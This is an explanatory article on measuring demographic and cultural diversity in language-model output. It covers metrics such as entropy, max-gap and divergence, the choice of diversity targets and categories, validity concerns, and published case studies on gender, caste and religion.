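# Measuring demographic and cultural diversity in generated text: metrics, automated labels and human judgement

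## What it means to measure who appears in generated text

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to a request, or prompt. Many prompts ask for people without specifying which people, such as a request for a list of scientists or a story about a nurse. Researchers who measure demographic and cultural diversity in generated text study who appears in the answers. They collect a model's answers, identify the people, groups and cultures in them, and calculate the share of each. They are measuring representation, which means who appears and in what proportion.

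*Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models* (Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues, 2023) begins with the request "Can you recommend a few CEOs to follow?" Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, named Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Steve Jobs. The list is not false, since all three ran famous companies, but it includes only white men.

Lahoti and colleagues call such a prompt under-specified because it leaves open an attribute (a characteristic such as gender, ethnicity or religion) that the answer will settle. By contrast, "Who is the CEO of Microsoft?", an example from Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, has one right answer, so variety among the replies is a sign of error. A request for a few CEOs has thousands of right answers, so checking each name for accuracy doesn't reveal who is missing. No single short list can include everybody,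 but it becomes a problem when the same kind of person appears in answer after answer, as happened with Flan-PaLM across 105 professions. Dhingra calls the result erasure.

The skew can also run in the opposite direction from the 2023 example. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six frontier models to create a CEO in the United States, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. The two results don't show a simple change over time, because these characters were invented, whereas Lahoti and colleagues had asked for real people. Still, a measure that checked only whether women were underrepresented would have missed the newer pattern. Researchers value such unprompted choices as evidence about what *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) calls "who is considered ordinary".

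### Four things that representation is not

The word diversity covers much more than who appears in generated text. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) separates a concept of diversity from the measures that quantify it, and notes that one concept can have many measures. Social scientists call the concept a measure is meant to capture its construct. People easily confuse representation with four other constructs: variety of wording, variety of ideas, stereotyping, and agreement with a population's opinions.

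*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) recommends a simple measure of variety in wording, which joins all of a model's outputs into one file and compresses it. Repeated phrases compress well, so a file that shrinks a lot contains repetitive text. But the people in a text can vary even when the wording hardly does, as in "The surgeon is a woman from Nigeria. The surgeon is a man from Korea. The surgeon is a woman from Peru." These surgeons come from three continents and include both women and men. Three quite different paragraphs about Zuckerberg, Musk and Jobs would score as more varied in wording, although all three people are men who led American technology companies.

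Variety of ideas is harder to measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models converge on the same ideas in different phrasing. In its best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor involving time, and their answers reportedly fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, ran a near-identical prompt on 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in only 13.6%, alongside many rarer comparisons. The answers were concentrated, but the earlier paper was wrong to describe them as two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas passed the similarity threshold of 0.8 that the earlier paper had used as a sign of convergence, because answers to one prompt share a topic and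 a format, which also raise the similarity score. Some convergence remained after this correction, since the original paper's pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often.

Using Shannon entropy to measure diversity does not determine what kind of diversity is being measured. Schaeffer and colleagues use it to summarise the spread of metaphors, which does not concern people, while Lahoti and colleagues use the same formula for gender and ethnicity.

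Stereotyping concerns how a text portrays a group that appears in it. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 short texts from five models from 2023, using prompts that mentioned no race, gender or sexual orientation, and distinguished three harms: omission, subordination and stereotyping. Some prompts involved a difference in power, such as a star student mentoring a student who needs help. A plain count of who appears treats both students equally, so a group's representation could increase even if its members appeared mostly in the weaker role.

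In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in five. Yet when the researchers ranked the occupations from most male to most female, the order was closer to people's stereotypes than to US labour statistics. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. All ten models' rankings were closer to the stereotypes, though sometimes only slightly (GPT-4o's tau was 0.57 with the stereotypes and 0.54 with the labour data).

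Agreement with opinions causes the most confusion because its name, "representativeness", is so similar. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) defines a model's representativeness as the match between its answers to survey questions and those of the US public. A model can portray the right mix of people and still get their views wrong. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had models answer as 640 fictional Koreans, balanced by design on sex, age, education and region. On eight policy questions, the answers of the main model they tested still differed from the national surveys by 31 percentage points on average. Under the original questionnaire, two fictional people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, while two real respondents did so 4% to 8% of the time.

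### From prompt to interpretation

To measure representation, researchers prompt a model, sample its answers, identify the people or cultural content in them, label what they find, calculate the share of each label, turn the shares into a score and interpret it. Errors can enter at every step, and later steps seldom correct them.

1. Prompt. Zheng and colleagues used some prompts that left demographic attributes out and others that required the model to state a character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. The two kinds produced different mixes of characters, by amounts that varied with the model and the attribute. An evaluator who demands these details and then reports the mix as the model's spontaneous habit has gone wrong before counting anyone.

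2. Sampled answers. One answer is weak evidence. Zheng and colleagues cite labour statistics in which women are 33.0% of US chief executives. Three names drawn at random from that group would all be men about 30% of the time (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67).

3. People or cultural content found. Software has to work out which words refer to whom. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, who studied generated stories about talking animals, give the example of a bear and a farmer in a store, where the farmer asks "her" a question. A program that attaches the pronoun to the wrong character loses the bear's gender. For culture, the corresponding task is to find the dishes, rituals or places that point to one.

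4. Labels. A label is the attribute value that a classifier or a person assigns, for example "woman" or "Asian". Shieh and colleagues inferred race from first names, partly with Florida voter records, which have no category for Middle Eastern or North African people. Anyone who labelled from those records alone would file such characters under other headings, such as White.

5. Shares. Some characters are unmarked: the text gives no evidence of the attribute. In the 23,800 stories that Finkley and colleagues collected, 40.6% of the animals had masculine pronouns and 2.2% feminine ones, while the rest were "it", "they" or simply "the pig". Masculine animals therefore make up two-fifths of all the characters, but 95% of those with a gender. Both figures are correct, and a reader who sees only one of them will get the wrong picture.

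6. Score. A single number discards information. Entropy, which is zero when everyone belongs to one group and highest when all groups have equal shares, comes out the same for nine men and one woman as for nine women and one man.

7. Interpretation. One can set the female CEOs of the newer models against the 33.0% of actual chief executives, the 49.8% of US residents or an even half. The size of the apparent skew changes each time although the texts do not. It is a mistake to present any one of these gaps as a plain fact about the model.

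The construct should be defined before all seven links. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) treat the evaluation of generative AI as social science measurement and distinguish four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as diversity. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, for instance "the shares of women, men and others among the people named in answers to questions about occupations". The third level is the measurement instruments (classifiers, instructions to raters, formulas), and the fourth is the measurements themselves. They argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument, which makes it hard to know what the number refers to and leaves people outside the field, including members of the groups concerned, with no definition to dispute.

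Human judgement follows the same chain. A person who labels one character at a time replaces only the classifier at the fourth link. In a side-by-side rating, a person reads two answers and picks the more diverse one, so they do the finding, labelling, counting and scoring all at once, using their own idea of diversity. If their verdict and an automated score disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which link is responsible.

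### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long measured constructs, which are ideas, such as socioeconomic status, that they cannot observe directly and must infer from observable properties. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their tests of such measurements to computing. One test is reliability, the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. The paper describes a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a swing that no real change in teaching could plausibly explain. To check reliability with generated text, an evaluator can label the same answers twice or draw a fresh set from the same model. If the developer has updated the model in the meantime, a different score may be correct.

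Validity is the degree to which a metric captures its construct, and a reliable metric can lack it. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement of height as

ĥ = h + ε,

where h is the true height and ε the error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. If they lean one way, more measurements only make the wrong answer steadier. On dating websites men overstate their height by more than women do, so no number of extra profiles would give the right difference between the sexes. A classifier that always labels non-binary characters as men or women has the same fault. It would be perfectly consistent, and another million stories would not help.

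Jacobs and Wallach describe validity as a matter of degree and list seven kinds of evidence that researchers can use to argue for it. Four of these matter most for representation.

Content validity is the extent to which a metric covers the whole concept it is meant to measure. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) gives the example of a measure of dialect diversity that includes only a few major dialects. Lahoti and colleagues had automated labels only for gender and ethnicity, with a single label, "other", for every gender besides male and female. Their scores may be adequate for ethnicity and, apart from that grouping, for gender, but they don't measure diversity in age, religion or disability.

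Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives "a false sense of security". For example, two programs that guess gender from first names will tend to agree, including on names they both get wrong.

A metric has discriminant validity if it does not track something it isn't meant to measure. Text length is the usual confound. Shaib and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between their compression measure and the number of words a model had written. Representation scores have a similar problem, since the entropy of an answer that names one person is zero whoever that person is, while a list of ten people can score high.

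Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the score. Jacobs and Wallach point to schools that began to teach to the test once test results determined teachers' ratings. Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women in the stories they studied arose in a comparable way, because developers overcorrected for an older bias. They note that 82.0% of the stories from GPT-2 XL, which predates today's methods of tuning on human feedback, had a male protagonist. GPT-2 XL differs from the newer models in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The animal stories point to another risk. A developer who set out only to lower the share of masculine characters could succeed while female bears remained rare, by getting the model to write "the bear" instead of "he".

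## Deciding what a diverse answer would look like

Anyone who scores a text for diversity needs a target, meaning the mix of people that would earn a perfect score, and reasonable people choose different targets. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a 2017 parade in Vancouver for Vaisakhi, a Sikh festival, which drew about 50,000 people. Whether the crowd was religiously diverse depends on what it is compared with. It was not diverse in the sense that almost everyone was Sikh. It was diverse in the sense that the main North American sects of Sikhism attended in proportion to their size, and also in the sense that most of the crowd, unlike most Canadians, were not Christians.

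### Four targets

Under equal shares, a perfect answer has the same number of people from every group. Such an answer gets the best possible score on both measures that Lahoti and colleagues used, entropy and max-gap (the largest group's share minus the smallest group's). Their paper leaves the definition of an "ideal diverse" response outside its scope, but these formulas imply one. Equal shares fit the ideal of equal participation and require no census, but they ignore how large the groups are. With four categories, a group that makes up 1% of a country should supply a quarter of the characters. If the evaluator then splits that group in two, its members should supply two-fifths, even though the country's population hasn't changed.

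An answer that matches a population gives each group the share it has in that population. Steel and colleagues trace the appeal of this target to representative democracy, and it is also practical because anyone can look up the figures. But choosing the population is difficult. In one of Steel and colleagues' examples, the staff of an engineering department have the same gender balance as recent engineering PhDs, but not as the university's undergraduates. The choice is harder still for a chatbot with users in many countries. And where one group is very large, an answer that matches the population may include only one person from outside that group, which can look like "abject tokenism" to someone with a different target.

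A third possibility is to match the actual makeup of an occupation or historical event, such as the share of women among chief executives. This won't mislead a reader who wants to know what the profession looks like, but that makeup reflects past exclusion. *Measuring Diversity* (2021), an explainer from Google's PAIR research group, describes a search for "CEO pictures" by someone who is not a white man. If the results show only white men, that person may feel that only white men can be CEOs.

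The choice between these targets often depends on whether the answer should show the world as it is or as it ought to be, and most prompts don't specify which. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) separate tests of fact from tests of values, with a third class for tests whose prompts leave the matter open, such as completing the sentence "The woman worked as". Under-specified prompts are open in the same way, so the evaluator has to choose the standard and should say so.

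The last target gives extra weight to groups that are usually left out. Steel and colleagues call this a normic concept of diversity. One category counts as the non-diverse norm, and a group is more diverse the fewer of its members belong to that category. The norm need not be a majority, since men can be the norm in a society with slightly more women. This target draws on ideas of social justice and, unlike a target of equal shares, treats a surplus of men differently from a surplus of women. Its weakness is that a group with no members from the norm counts as perfectly diverse, even if its members are all alike. If men are the norm, a model that made all 30 of its chief executives women would get the highest possible score.

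An evaluator can switch from one target to another without noticing. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* imagines a population in which four groups make up 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. One committee has shares of 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, and another has 0%, 20%, 20% and 60%. The first is closer to the population, since matching it would mean replacing a fifth of the members, compared with two-fifths for the second. The paper nevertheless suggests that the second might be more representative, which is true only if the fourth group has a history of exclusion and the evaluator gives it extra weight for that reason.

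### One list, four verdicts

Suppose a model names ten judges from an invented country with five ethnic groups, A to E. Group A is the largest and has long dominated the courts, while D and E have never had a judge. The model's list has five people from A, two from B and one each from C, D and E. The table shows how many names would have to change to reach each target.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Names to change | Verdict |
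|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's list | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Too many from A |
| Population | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nearly right |
| Serving judges | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Too few from A |
| Extra weight for D and E | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | Far too many from A |

The score is 3 whether the target is equal shares or the record of serving judges, but the text has too few people from A for one target and too many for the other. A developer who saw only the score would not know whether to add people from A or remove them.

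Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, require the evaluator to set the target by choosing a lower and an upper bound for each attribute's share. The score depends on how the actual share compares with these bounds. Their metrics were designed for systems that pick a few items from a larger pool, such as image search, but they also apply to lists of people. All four targets can be expressed as bounds. Bounds also suit short answers, because a list of ten people cannot match an exact target such as 13%. Google PAIR adds that a score can penalise a shortfall more heavily than an excess, which is a mild way of giving a group extra weight.

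Mitchell and colleagues want domain experts and a broad range of users to consider these settings, but asking more people won't necessarily produce agreement. *The Ever-Expanding Definition of "Diversity"*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study led by Miguel Unzueta in which people's ideologies helped determine what they counted as diverse.

### Choosing the categories

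Every target presupposes a list of groups, and that list often depends on the available data. Lahoti and colleagues took their catch-all gender label, "other", from their knowledge graph, a database of facts about people and things, and they acknowledge that it is a poor label. It also distorts the target, because entropy over three categories is highest when a third of the people are "other", a result few evaluators would choose. A rise in the share of "other" is also ambiguous, since the text may include several new groups or many more people from a single one.

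Many researchers don't report their categories. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on whether language models represent demographic groups. The papers cover models that imitate people or tailor advice to them, as well as models that write about them. For each attribute, an average of 38% of the papers that studied it did not list its subgroups. Only 22% of all the papers included any gender beyond women and men.

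These omissions were common in papers with positive conclusions. About 29% of the 211 papers concluded that models are representative, and of these, 35% did not specify the gender subgroups they considered and 47% did not specify the racial ones. Only 9% of papers with negative conclusions left out the racial subgroups. Similarly, 36% of the papers did not say which population their findings were about, and 45% of those were positive, compared with 22% of the papers explicitly about the United States. This doesn't prove that vagueness produces favourable results, because Sen and colleagues counted a paper as positive if it presented a successful method for reducing bias, and many such papers name no population (Lahoti and colleagues' is one of their examples). But readers can't check a claim of good representation without knowing which groups it covers.

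Scoring each attribute separately can also miss people who belong to two groups at once. Mitchell and colleagues describe a Black woman who searches for films and receives a list in which half star Black men and half star white women. The list is evenly split by both gender and race, but none of the films stars a Black woman. Counting combinations solves this, but seven ethnic groups and two genders already make fourteen combinations, more than a list of ten can hold. The evaluator therefore has to pool many answers before a missing combination is meaningful.

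Some people object to sorting people into demographic groups at all. Labelling a living scientist from her name or photograph means deciding who she is without asking her, and the label may be wrong, or correct but private. An invented character can't be harmed this way, though repeatedly using a few fixed categories can make those categories seem natural. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* repeats a related warning from feminist philosophy against assuming that people hold a particular outlook because they belong to a demographic group. These are good reasons to rely on what a text states, to publish totals rather than labels for named individuals, and to leave some people unlabelled, but weaker reasons to stop counting. Wang and colleagues draw on research into racial colour-blindness, which holds that ignoring race also means ignoring past and present discrimination.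 If nobody had sorted the names, Flan-PaLM's lists of white men would have gone unnoticed. Side-by-side ratings avoid explicit labels, but raters still have to notice which groups are represented.

### Caste and religion in 7,200 stories

In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) applied a population target to groups that most studies overlook. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model since replaced, for 500-word stories about births, weddings and deaths in the Indian states of Rajasthan, Odisha, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. They chose these events because the rituals usually reveal a family's religion and caste.

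Half the prompts asked only for a story, and half also asked the model to mention the main participants' caste where relevant. Each prompt came in three versions. The baseline started afresh every time, while the other two showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" story or "a different" one. The researchers generated 100 stories for each combination, 7,200 in total. They rejected prompts that asked for another caste or another religion, because the results would show only that the model could follow instructions.

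They then coded every story by hand. For religion, they looked for rituals, gods, scriptures and places of worship, and set aside about 8% of the stories as uncertain. One of these describes prayers, lullabies and a birth ceremony called Saathiya, none of which points clearly to one religion. For caste, they looked up each name in government lists and assigned it to one of four legal categories. Scheduled Castes include the Dalits, Scheduled Tribes are tribal communities outside the caste system, and Other Backward Classes are middle castes that remain marginalised. Everyone else falls under General castes, the socially dominant group. They compared each group's share of the stories with figures from the 2011 census.

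The table gives the percentage of birth stories about General castes.

| State | Population | Baseline | "Another" story | "A different" story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 27 | 70 | 16 | 27 |
| Odisha | 15 | 50 | 11 | 27 |
| Tamil Nadu | 5 | 52 | 12 | 27 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 20 | 76 | 73 | 65 |

General castes are heavily overrepresented in every state at baseline. The population figures for Uttar Pradesh are somewhat uncertain because the four categories add up to only 91%, but General castes would still be overrepresented by 47 percentage points even if they made up all of the missing 9%.

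The nudges had uneven effects. In Rajasthan, "another" overshot the population figure and "a different" matched it exactly, while in Uttar Pradesh neither made much difference. Yet in stories about deaths in Uttar Pradesh, each cut the General share from 77% to 23%. In Odisha, "a different" raised Scheduled Tribes to 70% of the death stories, against 22% of the population. An evaluator who tested only one state and one ritual could have concluded that such prompts work, fail or overcorrect. The significance tests for the nudged stories deserve less weight than those for the baseline, because the model saw its earlier stories each time, so the 100 results were not independent.

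Religion was harder to shift. Muslims are 19% of the population of Uttar Pradesh, but under all three versions of the prompt, every classifiable wedding story set there was Hindu. Seth and colleagues suspect a "winner-takes-all" effect, in which a small lead in the training data becomes near-total dominance in the output. This is plausible, but they could not inspect the training data, and they tested only one model, in English.

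Odisha is the exception, and it shows how a category can mislead. Under "a different", 97% of its death stories fell under "Other" religions, against 4% of the population. Many of these stories described rituals only as "tribal", without naming a tribe, and the coders put tribal religion under "Other". But the census must record most tribal people in Odisha as Hindu, because Scheduled Tribes are 22% of the population while Muslims and "Other" religions together are only 6%. Part of the apparent excess therefore comes from the coders and the census classifying tribal religion differently.

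Some of the castes in the generated stories did not seem to exist. One story is about the "Dashkumar" caste of Bijnor, a district in Uttar Pradesh. The appendix to *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* classes the name as a hallucination because the researchers could not find it in state or national records or on the web. Such names appeared in 18.2% of the caste stories from Odisha, 4.9% from Tamil Nadu, 2.8% from Rajasthan and 2.4% from Uttar Pradesh. A few may be real, since the researchers note that even government records document minority castes poorly. The charted shares for Odisha's birth stories add up to about 100% without these names, so a reader who looked only at the chart would not know about them.

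### When the shares fit but the relations do not

The wedding stories have a problem that can't be found by counting individuals. Seth and colleagues expected the model to underrepresent marriages between castes, which remain taboo in many Indian families, but it overrepresented them. They suggest that the model may choose the bride's and groom's castes independently.

If it does, the expected share of mixed marriages is

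Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of group i. This is the chance that two people drawn at random belong to different groups. The researchers left out Scheduled Tribes, for which they had no marriage statistics. Among the remaining people in Rajasthan, General castes make up 31%, Other Backward Classes 48% and Scheduled Castes 21%, so the formula gives 1 − (0.31² + 0.48² + 0.21²), or about 63%. The real rate is 2%.

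Seth and colleagues used population shares in the formula. A model that drew at random would presumably draw from its own distribution, so using the shares in its wedding stories is a fairer test. The table shows both, in percent, alongside the model's rate under the "different" prompt.

| State | Real rate | Random draw, population shares | Random draw, story shares | Model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
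| Rajasthan | 2 | 63 | 56 | 59 |
| Odisha | 14 | 57 | 54 | 54 |
| Tamil Nadu | 3 | 44 | 45 | 48 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 9 | 59 | 62 | 65 |

The fit with the story shares is very close. The original chart's caption describes the model's figures as shifts from the real rate, but the axis and the text suggest that they are the rates themselves. If the caption is correct, the fit is still good in Rajasthan but poorer in Odisha and Uttar Pradesh.

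A close fit does not prove that the model ignores the relation between the partners. Many of the nudged stories are about families learning to accept a marriage across caste lines, and use words such as "barriers" and "acceptance", so the difference in caste is the plot. A model could match the census for every caste and still portray a society in which most couples marry across caste lines. An evaluator has to count couples as well as individuals to detect this. Whether it is a fault depends on the target. If the target is the recorded rate of such marriages, it is a large error, but a reader who wants stories to make these marriages seem ordinary may welcome it.

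### When not to diversify

For some requests, more variety makes the answer worse. Wang and colleagues cite two examples from Google's Gemini, which produced racially diverse Nazis and suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor, for the role of the last emperor of China. They blame a habit of treating any distinction between groups as unfair. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rest on the assumption that a model should treat all groups alike.

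*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how instructions to be diverse affect the historical accuracy of generated images. The researchers assembled 756 records of who took part in historical events, then asked two image models of the time to depict the participants, with and without such an instruction. For DALL-E 3, one instruction cut the accuracy of the racial groups shown from 64.9% to 56.4%. Out of seven possible racial groups, the pictures showed on average about 1.3 more than the historical record without the instruction and 2.2 more with it. Software identified the race of each face, so classification errors may explain some of the surplus.

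In this scheme, a perfect diversity score is zero, which means the picture shows as many groups as the historical record. That is a sensible target for history, but it isn't sufficient alone. A picture of the American Founding Fathers as ten East Asian men would also score zero, because it shows one racial group, as does the record. Wan and colleagues therefore report the accuracy of the groups as well as the difference in their number.

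Other requests fix one attribute and leave the rest open. Lahoti and colleagues tested prompts such as one for female musicians, and plotted the share of women in the answers against the diversity of ethnicity, both of which should be high. Showing the model five examples of diverse lists made it the most likely to include men. A method in which the model criticised its own answer, rewrote it and voted on the rewrites did best at keeping to women while varying their ethnicity. A metric that averaged gender diversity and ethnic diversity into one number would have given higher scores to some of the answers that ignored the request.

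An evaluator should therefore sort the prompts before scoring them. When a prompt asks about particular historical people, the evaluator should measure accuracy and leave the result out of the diversity average. When a prompt specifies an attribute, the answer has to match it, and only the other attributes count towards diversity. When a prompt leaves everything open, the answer is scored against the chosen target. Mitchell and colleagues point out that appearing in the results of an unflattering request, such as a search for "jerks", benefits no one. If an evaluator gives extra weight to a marginalised group on such requests, the model gets a higher score for insulting that group.

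Wang and colleagues offer a way to test whether a model can tell these cases apart. In each of their eight benchmarks, 1,000 questions call for treating groups differently and 1,000 call for treating them the same, so a model that always does one or the other fails half of them. A diversity test could likewise pair "name some musicians" with "name some female musicians". Some prompts will still be hard to classify, such as a request for a story about unnamed soldiers in a real war, where the historical record limits who could plausibly appear but does not fully determine it. Evaluators should decide how to classify such prompts before seeing the answers. Otherwise, they could dismiss an embarrassing result by deciding that the prompt never called for diversity.

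## Collecting answers and turning counts into a score

After choosing a target and sorting the prompts, an evaluator has to word the questions, decide how often to ask them, and turn counts of the people in the answers into a score. Each step can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### Writing the prompts

Most researchers use templates, which are sentences with a blank to fill. Lahoti and colleagues built their people-diversity dataset from ten templates and 105 professions from Wikipedia. Five templates take only a profession ("Who are your favorite chemists?"), and five also have a slot for an adjective ("Name a few famous chemists"). That slot holds one of six words or stays empty, so all possible combinations give 40 prompts per profession and 4,200 in total.

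Templates keep the phrasing the same across professions, so phrasing can't cause a difference between the results for chemists and nurses. But the six adjectives in the templates are celebrity, famous, influential, popular, prominent and top, so many of the prompts specify fame as well as a profession. The list of professions has separate entries for singers, songwriters and singer-songwriters but none for teachers, farmers or lawyers. As a result, an average over all the prompts reflects entertainers more than most other workers.

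An alternative is to use requests from real users. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, labelled a sample from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that many requests were under-specified and had several valid answers. However, real requests differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to tell why two scores differ. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found a reasonable compromise in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, which studies the variety of factual claims rather than of people. They took 1,000 templates written by people, kept the 479 that seek information, and used the same random 200 for every topic.

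Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the diversity score. In *Growing a Tail*, Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for three influential people from the nineteenth century, ten times each, which gave 30 names per model. They then added the words "answer from diverse perspectives". For GPT-4 and Gemini, which they used through a chat window, the number of different names rose from 5 to 9 when these words came before the question, but only to 7.5 when they came after it. For the other six models, the words worked better after the question (6.7 names) than before it (5.3). Two models are too few to show that position matters in general, but an evaluator should still try several paraphrases and report how much the score varies among them.

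Any report of a result should also state the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. When Shur-Ofry and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1 in the six models that allowed this, the answers included more individuals, but the mix of groups changed little. The number of different names nearly doubled, from 4.3 to 7.8, while the share of women rose only from 17% to 21%.

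### Entropy and max-gap

Once the people have labels, let pᵢ be the share of group i. Entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where an empty group contributes nothing. The result is in bits, and it measures how hard it is to guess the group of a person picked at random. With K groups the highest possible value is log₂ K, which is 1 bit for two groups and 1.58 bits for three. A list of seven men and three women has an entropy of

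−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits.

Its max-gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The list scores much better on entropy than on max-gap because entropy falls only slightly for small departures from an even split. Going from five men and five women to seven and three lowers entropy by 0.12 bits, while going from seven and three to nine and one lowers it by 0.41 bits. Max-gap rises by 0.4 both times.

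If the evaluator adds a third category, "other", that nobody on the list belongs to, the entropy stays at 0.88 bits but the maximum rises from 1 bit to 1.58, so the list drops from 88% of the maximum to 56%. The max-gap rises to 0.7 because the smallest share is now zero. Even a list of five men and five women would have a max-gap of 0.5. Readers need to know all the categories, including the empty ones, to interpret either score.

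Dividing entropy by its maximum gives a score between 0 and 1. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) uses this score to compare the spread of human and model responses to questions with different numbers of options. Lahoti and colleagues do not divide by the maximum, so that every attribute has the same unit, and they warn that their gender and ethnicity scores are not comparable with each other.

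Max-gap is easier to explain than entropy, but it ignores how people are distributed among the groups between the largest and the smallest. Twenty people split 8, 8, 2 and 2 among four groups have the same gap as twenty people split 8, 5, 5 and 2, though the second split is more even (an entropy of 1.86 bits against 1.72). When a short list leaves any group out, the smallest share is zero and max-gap is the share of the largest group.

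### One answer or many

Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten times to name a scientist, and it names five men and five women, one per answer. Each answer includes only one gender, so its entropy is zero, and the average entropy of the ten answers is also zero. If the evaluator pools the ten names before calculating entropy, the result is 1 bit, the highest possible for two groups.

Lahoti and colleagues average over answers, so they would give this model the lowest score. Zheng and colleagues, whose prompts ask for a single character, pool the 30 characters from each combination of country, role and prompt type. If every answer counts equally, the two approaches are related by

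pooled entropy = average entropy within answers + variation between answers.

In the example, all the diversity is in the last term.

Scoring each answer separately and averaging the scores measures the diversity one reader sees, so it suits requests for a list. Pooling the answers before scoring shows the diversity across a population of users, and it is the only meaningful method when each answer contains one person. However, pooling across professions can hide a lack of diversity within each one. If every nurse is a woman and every chief executive is a man, equal numbers of answers about the two professions have a pooled gender entropy of 1 bit, although each profession alone has zero. An evaluator should pool answers to the same prompt, score each prompt, then average the scores across professions.

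Neither score measures whether the same individuals recur across answers. Ten answers that each name the same man and the same woman score 1 bit within answers and 1 bit pooled. Kirsten and colleagues counted individuals instead, using prompts such as a request for a short story about a well-known chemist. Ten separate answers contained between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average, depending on the model. Asking for several responses at once produced more names for every model, and asking for alternatives in follow-up turns produced even more. A score based on requests for lists is therefore a poor guide to what people see when each asks for one example.

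### Other scores for the same list

Entropy and max-gap ignore which group is the larger one. A divergence, which measures the distance between the shares in the text and a reference distribution, does not. Zheng and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the reference, Q the shares in the text and M the average of the two, it is

JSD = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q).

This is the "variation between answers" from the previous equation, applied to two distributions instead of ten answers. It is 0 when the text matches the reference and 1 when the two share no group.

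Intermediate scores are hard to interpret without examples. An all-male text scores only 0.31 when compared with an even split. Zheng and colleagues prompted six models to state characters' race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, then compared the results with resident populations. The models averaged between 0.51 and 0.61. A model would score in about that range if every character came from one group that made up 20% to 30% of the population.

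Another option is to convert entropy into an effective number of groups, 2^H, as the ecologist Lou Jost recommended in 2006. Seven men and three women make 1.84 effective groups, meaning they are as diverse as 1.84 groups of equal size. Wright and colleagues prefer this scale because its ratios make sense. Going from four equal groups to eight doubles the effective number but raises entropy by only half, from 2 bits to 3.

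| Score | 7 men, 3 women | 3 men, 7 women | 7 men, 3 women, empty "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Percentage of maximum entropy | 88 | 88 | 56 |
| Max-gap | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Effective number of groups | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Divergence from US chief executives (33% women) | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The effective number belongs to a family called the Hill numbers, which differ in the weight they give to rare groups. As *The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019) explains, order 0 counts the groups present, however small they are. Order 1 is the exponential of entropy. Order 2 is one divided by the chance that two people drawn at random belong to the same group. Suppose a list of twenty people from five groups, split 14, 3, 1, 1 and 1, becomes a list of ten people from each of two groups. Order 0 diversity falls from 5 to 2 and order 1 diversity from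 2.7 to 2.0, but order 2 diversity rises from 1.9 to 2.0. A developer who used order 2 would record an improvement even though three of the five groups had disappeared. Low orders are better when the concern is that small groups will be lost.

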